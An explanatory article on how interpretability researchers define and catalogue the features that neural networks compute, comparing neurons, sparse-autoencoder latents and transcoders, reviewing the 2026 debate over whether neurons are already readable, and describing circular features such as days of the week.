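# Which kinds of features neural networks compute, and how to catalogue them

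## What a feature is, and what it means to catalogue the kinds

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, but nobody specifies which properties of the input the network should pick out. Researchers have found parts of trained image classifiers that respond to edges, curves or the heads of dogs, and parts of language models that respond to apostrophes or to text in brackets. They call the properties that a network represents in this way its features. The study of features, and of the computations that connect them, is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings.

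Researchers have described thousands of individual features but agree much less about what kinds there are. With a good catalogue of kinds, they could predict what they would find in unexamined parts of a network, and perhaps in networks that haven't been trained yet. To make one, a researcher has to choose what to list, find out what each item represents, sort the items, and check whether the same kinds appear with a different method or in a different network.

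### Neurons, directions and the residual stream

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as a channel that all the components share: each layer reads from it and adds its own result. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer turns the stream h into

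h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), where MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each hidden unit of the MLP is a neuron. One row of W₁ is the vector the neuron uses to read the stream, and the matching column of W₂ is the vector it adds to the stream.

In a toy example, the stream holds three numbers. The first is 1 when the current word is "York", the second is 1 when the previous word was "New", and the third stands for "large American city". At the end of "New York" the stream holds (1, 1, 0). A neuron with reading vector (2, 2, 0) and bias −3 computes 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the neuron's activation is 1. If the neuron's output vector is (0, 0, 1.5), it adds 1 × (0, 0, 1.5) and the stream becomes (1, 1, 1.5). At the end of "Duke of York" the stream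 holds (1, 0, 0), the sum is −1, ReLU returns 0, and the neuron adds nothing. So this neuron combines two features into a third only when both are present.

Real streams are much longer. The stream in Pythia-70M, a small model studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), has 512 numbers. We also have no reason to expect a single coordinate of a real stream to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment. If we mix all the coordinates with an arbitrary invertible transformation and undo the mixing in the weights that read them, the model computes exactly what it did before. A property may therefore lie along any direction, including one that combines many coordinates. MLP neurons differ because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately,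 which makes their axes special. It is therefore at least sensible to ask what one neuron stands for, though there may be no clean answer.

### Rival definitions

The word "feature" has no settled meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features: single neurons, directions, the items that a sparse autoencoder learns (explained below), and the nodes of a circuit, which is a diagram of the parts that produce some behaviour. Philosophers cleared up some of this confusion long ago for other subjects. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) separate the content of a representation, such as *curve* or *positive sentiment*, from its vehicle, the neuron or direction that carries the content. What a network represents and what carries it are separate research questions,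 but researchers use "feature" for both content and vehicle. Williams and colleagues ask them to keep the two senses apart.

That still leaves open which contents count. The most permissive answer is any function of the input, and the glossary of *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) comes close to this with "a scalar function of the input". Elhage and colleagues object that this is too broad. *Cat* and *car* look like two features, while *cat plus car* looks like a mixture of them, but the definition counts all three as features. A catalogue built on it would never end, and no entry could be wrong.

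A second answer admits only properties that people can understand and name. Every entry would then be readable. But Elhage and colleagues point to AlphaFold, the protein-structure model. If it relies on a chemical pattern that no chemist has noticed, that pattern surely belongs in the catalogue. A milder case comes from image networks, where Olah and colleagues were at first baffled by neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. These neurons turned out to help find the edges of objects, but under a strict naming rule they would not have counted as features until someone understood them. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that lack a natural human description, and they add a causal test. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and also influences how the concept shows up in behaviour. The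 test excludes information that an outsider could extract from the activations but that the network never uses.

Other researchers define a feature as a basic variable of the algorithm that the network runs, so finding features is like decompiling a lost program to recover its variables. This definition would make a catalogue most clearly about the network, but it is hard to apply. Suppose a network labels pictures of black pawns, white pawns, black knights and white knights. It can be described with two variables, colour and piece, with four variables, one for each combination, or with a list of every training picture and its label. All three descriptions predict the labels equally well on the training pictures, so the length of the catalogue depends on which program one takes the network to be running. Williams and colleagues doubt that there must be one true decomposition. Biologists study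 cells, organs and organisms without asking which level is the real one, and on this view a decomposition is justified if it helps people to predict and intervene. That is reasonable for an engineer with a purpose in mind but less satisfying for a cataloguer, because it implies that the number of kinds may depend on the purpose.

Elhage and colleagues preferred a fourth definition: a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear repeatedly in capable vision models, while *cat plus car* presumably does not. The definition also includes properties that today's networks represent only in tangled form, provided that a larger network, which nobody has built yet, would give them their own neurons. The definition is slightly circular, as they admit, and checking a doubtful entry would require training that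 larger network.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, concluded that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature, but that work can continue without one. Most researchers use a loose compromise. They count a property of the input as a feature if something inside the network tracks it and changing that thing alters the output in a sensible way.

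### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A catalogue of features is hard to build by listing what each neuron responds to, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem to have nothing in common. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images they generated to excite the neuron showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so it does not detect some subtle quality that cats share with cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

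The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in a toy network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. A negative bias followed by ReLU can filter out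 this interference if neighbours are rarely active together. The experiment proves that superposition can happen, but how much of it happens in large networks is disputed.

Polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one explanation of it, but people in the field often conflate them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives other possible causes. For example, a layer might have fewer features than neurons but still store them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons, so that each neuron responds partly to several features. A commenter on the post adds that a direction may look polysemantic only because the observer lacks the concept it represents. To someone who has never studied thermodynamics, a direction that tracks entropy would seem to respond to two unrelated things, heat and the mixing of gases.

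Bricken and colleagues make the same point with a calculation. Four equally common situations, A to D, each call for a different next token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the network always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

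### The sparse autoencoder

If features do lie along overlapping directions, someone has to find out which directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on recorded activations of the first. Cunningham and colleagues give it in its plainest form. For an activation vector x,

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

The rows f₁, f₂, … of the matrix M are the learned directions. The first equation computes how active each one is, and the second rebuilds x as a weighted sum of them. M has more rows than x has numbers, so the dictionary (the whole list of directions) can be longer than the layer is wide. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

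‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations in c, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. A larger α makes this sum smaller but the reconstruction less accurate. The rows of M have a fixed length because otherwise training could shrink the penalty just by lengthening them and scaling down c.

Bricken and colleagues used a close variant, with separate weights for the two steps, on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. They trained it on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 items. The researcher chooses the number of items, so that number is not by itself a discovery about the network. The training objective also doesn't measure what a direction means or how it affects the network's output. Many researchers, including Sharkey and colleagues, therefore call the items latents and treat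 whether a given latent matches a feature as a separate question. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they found similar features in different models and took this as a hint of something real.

### From a list to kinds

One latent that Cunningham and colleagues examined responds almost only to apostrophes. When they ablated it, removing its contribution from the stream, the prediction of "s" fell most, as one would expect because "s" follows the apostrophe in "let's" and many possessives. But the latent doesn't respond to every apostrophe. Two others cover different cases, one for words such as "they'll" and one for words such as "don't". Listing these latents takes three entries, but cataloguing their kinds also requires deciding whether they are three versions of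 one thing, and whether a latent for commas would be a fourth. Calling a group a kind means guessing that its members share more than the trait used to group them, so that one can learn about the rest by studying a few. Curve detectors are such a group. Each responds to one orientation, so anyone who has found most of the orientations knows what the missing detectors should look like.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that if the same features form in every network, one could imagine "a kind of 'periodic table of visual features'", observed and catalogued across models. If not, researchers would have to study a few important networks one by one. The group described its evidence for recurrence as anecdotal. The same year, it sorted the early neurons of InceptionV1 into families by hand and asked whether the families were fundamental clusters or a helpful but somewhat arbitrary taxonomy.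 The group suspected that some families were real and said that many others were categories of convenience.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asked the same kind of question about language models in January 2023, when researchers knew far less about them. He asked which features the models learn, where in the network these features occur, and which appear in small, large and enormous models. These questions are about a population, so even careful study of a single neuron won't answer them.

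Researchers have sorted features in three main ways. The most common is by what a feature responds to. Elhage and colleagues note that features in image networks respond to things ranging from curves to emotions and famous people. Williams and colleagues add that a network might also represent relations, or whole facts such as that Paris is the capital of France. The second way is by what a feature does. Some language-model neurons, for instance, matter mainly because they help to produce a particular word. The third is by the form of the representation, which may be a single neuron, a direction across many neurons, or a curve or surface in activation space. The form can be hard to determine even for one concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal in language models. Researchers found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but this does not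 rule out other structures that also carry refusal.

The three sortings can put the same latent in different groups. The apostrophe latent belongs with punctuation latents when sorted by input, but with other latents that predict "s" when sorted by effect. The second group might well include a latent that responds to nouns about to become plural.

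## Choosing the unit: neurons or learned features

Sorting apostrophe latents assumes that latents are the unit to catalogue. The obvious alternative is neurons, since a network has a fixed number of them and researchers can list them without training a second network. Most interpretability researchers nevertheless moved from neurons to latents around 2023. In 2026, several groups argued that the move was a mistake, or at least premature. Much of the dispute is about how to count neurons and latents.

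### Why researchers left neurons

A neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars became the standard example of why neurons make bad catalogue entries. But one example doesn't show how common such neurons are. Bricken and colleagues tried to find out in 2023 by comparing the 512 neurons of their one-layer transformer with the latents of a 4,096-item dictionary.

One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored a sample of neurons and latents without knowing which was which. For each unit he looked at text from 11 bands of activation, evenly spaced between zero and the unit's maximum. He then rated his best explanation on how confident he was, how well it fitted the text and the tokens that the unit makes more likely, and how specific it was. He scored 412 bands from 162 neurons and latents, each out of 14. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he couldn't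 even guess what the unit represented.

Looking only at the texts that activate a neuron most strongly is quicker, but many neurons that seem to respond to a single feature in those texts turn out to respond to several at weaker activations. Jermyn's scores give weak activations the same weight as strong ones.

An automated test supported his judgment. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote an explanation of each unit and then used it to predict which next tokens the unit would promote. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Some latents had no counterpart among the neurons. One responds to Hebrew text, and the neuron that tracks it best has a correlation with it of only 0.1, so a catalogue of that layer's neurons would have no entry for Hebrew.

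This was good evidence about a very small model. A layer with 512 neurons that has to represent Hebrew, web requests and academic citations has more need to share neurons among features than a layer with many thousands. The comparison also favored the latents somewhat. The group left out 460 of the 4,096 because they never or almost never activated, and replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction lost 21% of the benefit that the layer normally provides. Still, the gap between 0 and 12 was large, and for the next two years most new work on features used dictionaries.

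### Circuits built from neurons

We can judge a unit by how readable it is, and also by how few such units it takes to account for something the model does. Researchers had also assumed that latents do better than neurons on the second test. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

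Their main task was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents" the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. Let m be the difference between the scores the model gives to the right and the wrong verb. The researchers ranked all units by their estimated effect on m, kept the top few as the circuit, and set every other unit to its average activation. They then computed

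faithfulness = (m of the circuit − m of the empty circuit) / (m of the full model − m of the empty circuit)

where the empty circuit has every unit at its average. If the full model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the empty circuit by 0 and the chosen circuit by 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula after averaging out the circuit itself and leaving the rest alone. It should be close to 0, because otherwise the rest of the network can do the job too.

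About 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures, roughly matching circuits built from latents. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons for two reasons. First, researchers had used the MLP's output, the vector after W₂, whose individual coordinates have no special meaning. Arora and colleagues used the activations before W₂ and got circuits about a hundred times smaller. Second, the remaining gap came from the usual method for estimating each unit's effect, integrated gradients, which averages the slope of m over several steps between two inputs and is slow and noisy in deep models. They instead held the nonlinear parts of the network fixed, so they needed only one backward pass.

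A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. Two hundred neurons may settle the choice between "is" and "are" while each of them does several other things in other sentences. The test sentences also came from four templates, so they were much more regular than ordinary text. In the group's second, harder case, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. The researchers found small sets of neurons that carry the intermediate step from city to state, and they could change the answer by changing those neurons. This is closer to what a catalogue needs, because we can name what these neurons do.

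### The case that neurons were readable all along

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata made a much broader claim in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presents as a working hypothesis. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons of InceptionV1, and that people can now understand most neurons in modern models without a dictionary. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues that made the cat-and-car neuron famous.

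Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. The journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains how Cammarata came to this view. Researchers had studied the neuron by generating images that excite it as strongly as possible. The training pictures contain so many cats and dogs that this procedure tends to add whiskers and fur whether or not they are needed to excite the neuron. Cammarata's team kept the procedure close to how real pictures activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppresses it most. Fox faces, jets of flame, pointed car fronts and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat excited it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. Olah and colleagues also reported that cat legs excite the neuron, and these fit a V less obviously.

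The other old example was a circuit in which a car detector fed into a group of dog neurons, so the network seemed to be storing "car" in whatever neurons had spare capacity. On the new reading, those neurons detect objects that face the camera and have left-right symmetry, as dogs and cars do in many photographs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads out the supposedly hidden combination. He knows of no other published circuit of this type, so much of the visual case for superposition rested on one example.

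高's retraining experiments are stronger evidence than his reinterpretation of old pictures, which depends heavily on the interpreter's judgment. He gave InceptionV1 some ordinary architectural improvements that researchers had introduced since 2014 to help deep layers learn, and kept its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. For example, one neuron responded to cars in general, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons leads a network to pack unrelated things together, which predicts that the small versions would be the messiest. In the most extreme test he reports, the team cut one layer from 480 neurons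 to 10 and retrained from scratch. A single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two more neurons covered circles.

So a shortage of neurons doesn't by itself produce arbitrary mixtures, at least in an image classifier. Elhage and colleagues' toy network behaved differently, perhaps because it had to recover every feature separately. A classifier can merge ten kinds of curve and lose only a little accuracy. But Cammarata says the original InceptionV1 architecture still gives messy deep layers when he retrains it, and anyone cataloguing an existing network has to take its architecture as it is.

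For the remaining mixed neurons, he proposes a rival explanation, which he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, then comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic. Under superposition, knowing one thing a neuron responds to gives us almost no information about the others, because many other packings would have worked equally well. Under recursive generalization, the responses are linked by how they developed, so the neuron is still a sensible catalogue entry.

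People are good at finding chains. 高's example is a neuron that begins with rapeseed flowers and ends up covering yellow objects, round objects, dogs in flower fields and broccoli. Steps this loose could connect almost anything, so the hypothesis has real content only if the offshoots appear during training in the order of the chain. Cammarata has watched neurons grow over training and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, including in the least legible neurons he could find in the old architecture. This is the right kind of evidence, but a tally over randomly chosen neurons, with the links predicted before anyone looked at the next stage of training, would be more convincing.

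Ruling out superposition would not establish recursive generalization, because the toy calculation by Bricken and colleagues produces a mixed neuron without either one.

### How the count affects the 90% figure

The number that people quote from the essay concerns neuron "poles", which need some explanation. The neuron in the "New York" example used ReLU, so its activation could never be negative. In many recent language models a neuron multiplies two readings of the stream h:

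a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The first factor works as a gate, which is close to zero when g · h is strongly negative and grows when g · h is positive. The second factor can have either sign. If g · h is 2, the activation is about 5.3 when u · h is 3 and about −5.3 when u · h is −3. The neuron adds its output vector to the stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second, and the two cases may have quite different meanings. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and judges them separately.

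In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Even counting poles instead of neurons changes the catalogue. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two poles with one job each, rather than as a single neuron with two jobs.

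How a rater treats weak activations makes a bigger difference. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. A rater who ignores everything below half of the neuron's maximum activation sees only the ship and concludes that the neuron responds to one thing. A rater who lowers the cutoff to a tenth also sees steam engines, and must decide whether they and the *Titanic* are one thing (the age of steamships, say) or two. The way of setting the cutoff also matters. If the neuron is nearly always quiet, the top 1% of its activations may include very weak ones that a cutoff at half the maximum would exclude. When Cammarata considers strong activations in the sets he has studied more closely, the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures rises to about 97%, though the samples are small.

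A high activation cutoff can hide whole concepts that a neuron responds to, making the neuron seem more selective than it is. The cutoff is defensible if weak activations are just fainter responses to the neuron's main concept, but *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports evidence against this in several types of language model. Even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept also responded to others, and the activations for different concepts tended to fall into separate ranges with little overlap.

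Bad tools can also push the figure the other way by making related activations look unrelated. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but the tool did not detect this link because it analyzed only the preceding text. If a neuron responds to the same idiom in English and Chinese, no tool can settle whether that is one job or two, so someone has to decide.

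Cammarata doesn't think much depends on the exact figure, and says he included one because early reviewers felt lost without it. That seems right, but it also means the 90% can't be compared directly with the 2023 median of 0. Jermyn was scoring a one-layer model, gave weak activations full weight and had to find one hypothesis that covered everything. Cammarata's audits concern a far larger model and allow for offshoots. Neurons may well have become more readable since 2023, but some of the difference comes from how readability was measured.

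### Which activations the model depends on

We can partly test how much weak activations matter by removing them and seeing what happens. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

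For every token, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.0, that would be a rise to 2.058, which means the probability it gives to the correct next token falls by about 6% on (geometric) average. Neurons had most of their influence when their activation was above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A cataloguer who concentrates on strong activations is therefore looking at the part of a neuron's behaviour that the model uses most, though the average loss over ordinary text can hide a large increase on a few unusual tokens.

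The second result defines "one thing" by a neuron's causal role rather than by the resemblance among the texts that activate it. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components drive a neuron on a given input and which later components use its output, then grouped similar traces into what they call modes. Texts on different subjects can belong to one mode if the neuron plays the same causal role in all of them. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The group accepts that some neurons are polysemantic, but found that their modes are few enough to list and that short descriptions predict fairly well when neurons fire.

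For a catalogue, this works better than counting topics because it replaces a judgement about which words belong together with a measurement. The cataloguer must still decide how similar two traces must be to count as one mode, and how small a mode must be to ignore.

### What a neuron writes

A simpler way to define a neuron's role is by its output vector alone, which stays the same whatever causes the neuron to fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, asked what those vectors mean.

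Their best example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires when the prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and also when it concerns John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely, although its inputs alone make it look polysemantic. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The activation's sign also matters. The neuron's gate is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector from the residual stream.

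In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This claim is in one way weaker than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still fire in many unrelated situations as long as it added the same thing in each. The neuron that adds "John" has one entry in a catalogue sorted by effect and at least two in one sorted by input. The entry "adds John" is short and correct, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know when the model is dealing with password crackers.

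Shone and Dunlap took up two other old objections to neurons. One was that each layer might represent concepts in its own way, which would make entries from different layers hard to compare. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. The other objection was that the model spreads each fact over many neurons. They found that it does, since one usually has to change many neurons before the model gets a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. A neuron catalogue is therefore unlikely to contain an entry for the fact that Paris is the capital of France, though it might well contain entries for the related concepts that the model uses to recall it.

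### Replies from the sceptics

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, late November 2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole MLP, and six were mixtures of experts. The test allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

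In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, Google's open model family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
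| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Part of the rise may come from the test itself, because larger models start with a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller absolute allowance. The numbers are also compatible with each neuron having one main job, since a large model could use many single-purpose neurons at once. But they weaken the hope that sparsity will make predictions short to explain. The 200 neurons of the agreement circuit only determine which of two verb forms the model favours, with everything else held at its average. Preserving nearly everything the largest Gemma 3 model predicts about one next token takes more than 250,000 neurons.

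The group also looked at the original test, in which Tigges and colleagues had left alone the shared expert, a small MLP that every token passes through. With its neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. Ranking all the neurons together and keeping only as many as the 2.9% allowance requires lowers the figure to 12%. Both figures are small but well above 7.8%.

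A more interesting objection is that expert neurons look very selective only on the tokens that the router sends them, where their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This suggests that much of the selectivity comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. The group has not repeated the check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

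*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) views the same filtering more favourably. It reports that expert neurons are clearly less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and proposes treating a whole expert as the unit because the router sends it only a family of related tokens. The two readings are compatible. The router's sorting is part of how the network works, but a catalogue entry for an expert neuron should specify that it describes the neuron's responses only among tokens that reach the expert. Routing can't explain the 90% figure, because Qwen3-32B is a dense model and has no router.

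All these measurements also depend on the text researchers run through the model. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the Goodfire results hold for gibberish, jailbreak prompts, system prompts, strange tokens that disrupt a model's behavior, and patterns the model has to learn within the prompt. This is a fair question because a neuron that looks like a *Titanic* neuron on ordinary web text might do something else on rarer text, and many people want a catalogue specifically for unusual cases.

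Other researchers object to the tone as much as to the data. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch. It also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because a correct one-sentence description of every neuron would still not explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce one word.

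### Which unit for which purpose

For a catalogue of what the MLP layers compute, neurons now look like the better starting point. The list of neurons is complete by construction, and it stays the same when another group repeats the work. It also needs no extra training or labels, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) use this advantage in safety work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Further training leaves neuron 2760 of layer 28 in place, so researchers can compare its behaviour before and after. The drawback is that some entries will mix several features, and some features, like Hebrew in the one-layer model, may have no neuron of their own.

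Latents, unlike neurons, let a researcher choose a small dictionary for an overview or a large one for fine distinctions, and find directions that no neuron matches. But the dictionary only approximates the network, and Arora and colleagues point out that the part it fails to reconstruct is uninterpretable. Broad latents split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, and a general latent can fail to fire in cases that a more specific one has absorbed. Training the dictionary again may also produce different latents.

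The residual stream has no neurons to list, so a catalogue of it needs learned directions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among MLP neurons. If they overlapped everywhere, she argues, interference would cause too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. She also cites a method that splits a model's weights into separate working parts and finds fewer live parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If she is right, a sparse autoencoder can help separate overlapping features in the stream, but there is little overlap for it to separate in the MLPs.

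A third option, the transcoder, suits people who want to trace how one feature produces another. Instead of rebuilding a vector, as a sparse autoencoder does, a transcoder takes the vector that enters an MLP and tries to predict the vector that comes out:

y = W_d ReLU(W_e h′ + b_e) + b_d, trained so that y ≈ MLP(h′)

A transcoder's hidden layer is much wider than that of the MLP it imitates, and training keeps most of it inactive on any one input. Each latent has a reading vector and an output vector, as a neuron does, so one can follow a chain of latents from layer to layer. A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one point but not how the MLP computed them. However, a transcoder may compute the right output differently from the original layer, and wherever its output is inexact, part of the model's behaviour goes unexplained. Arora and colleagues repeated a well-known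 transcoder study of cities and state capitals with plain neurons and got analogous results. For tasks of that size, it makes sense to try neurons first and train a transcoder only if the neuron circuit is too large or too mixed to interpret.

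## When a feature is not a single direction

An activation is a single number, so a catalogue of neurons or latents treats each feature as something that can only be more or less present. This works for features like Hebrew text or apostrophes, but less well for the day of the week, where we want to know which day is represented and how the seven days are related.

Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and place day k on a circle at angle 2πk/7:

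v(k) = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart on the circle, so adding n days is a rotation by 360n/7 degrees from any starting day. Counting Monday as day 0, Wednesday is day 2, at about 103 degrees. Adding four days rotates it by about 206 degrees, to Sunday at about 309 degrees. Adding four days to Saturday goes past 360 degrees and ends at Wednesday, so the week wraps round without a special rule.

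A list of single directions could record this with one entry per day, but then nothing in the seven entries would show that Tuesday follows Monday, and adding days would require a table of 49 sums. The list could instead have only two entries, one per axis, but neither means much alone. For example, the first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday.

### Circles in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues turned this intuition into a definition in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first case, and a separate direction for each dog breed an example of the second. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible,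 and the circle of days comes close to being irreducible.

To search for such features, they took sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and clustered latents with similar directions. They then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and examined the shape the points formed. Three GPT-2 clusters formed circles, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. Mistral had circles for days and months. When they scored 1,000 GPT-2 clusters for irreducibility, the days cluster ranked 9th, the years cluster 15th and the months cluster 28th.

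Engels and colleagues found only these few examples among 1,000 clusters. They couldn't tell whether such features are rare, or whether they had failed to interpret other high-scoring clusters, missed shapes with more than two dimensions, or used too weak a clustering method. The study shows that circular features exist but gives little evidence of how common they are.

The researchers also tested whether models use the circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral got 31 of 49 weekday problems right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On the equivalent month problems, they got 125 and 143 out of 144. The researchers fitted a circle to the activations at the day or month token, moved the point to another day's position, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that token.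 GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the weekday problems right, so having the circle doesn't guarantee that a model can do the arithmetic.

The interventions show that the models read the starting day or month from the circle, but not that they add by rotating it. Llama-3.1-8B apparently doesn't add this way, according to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). When asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and maps 14 back to February. The model uses the same addition mechanism for other tasks, and builds it from features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. The catalogue entry "Months, circular" therefore correctly describes how the model represents months, but not how it calculates with them.

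### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

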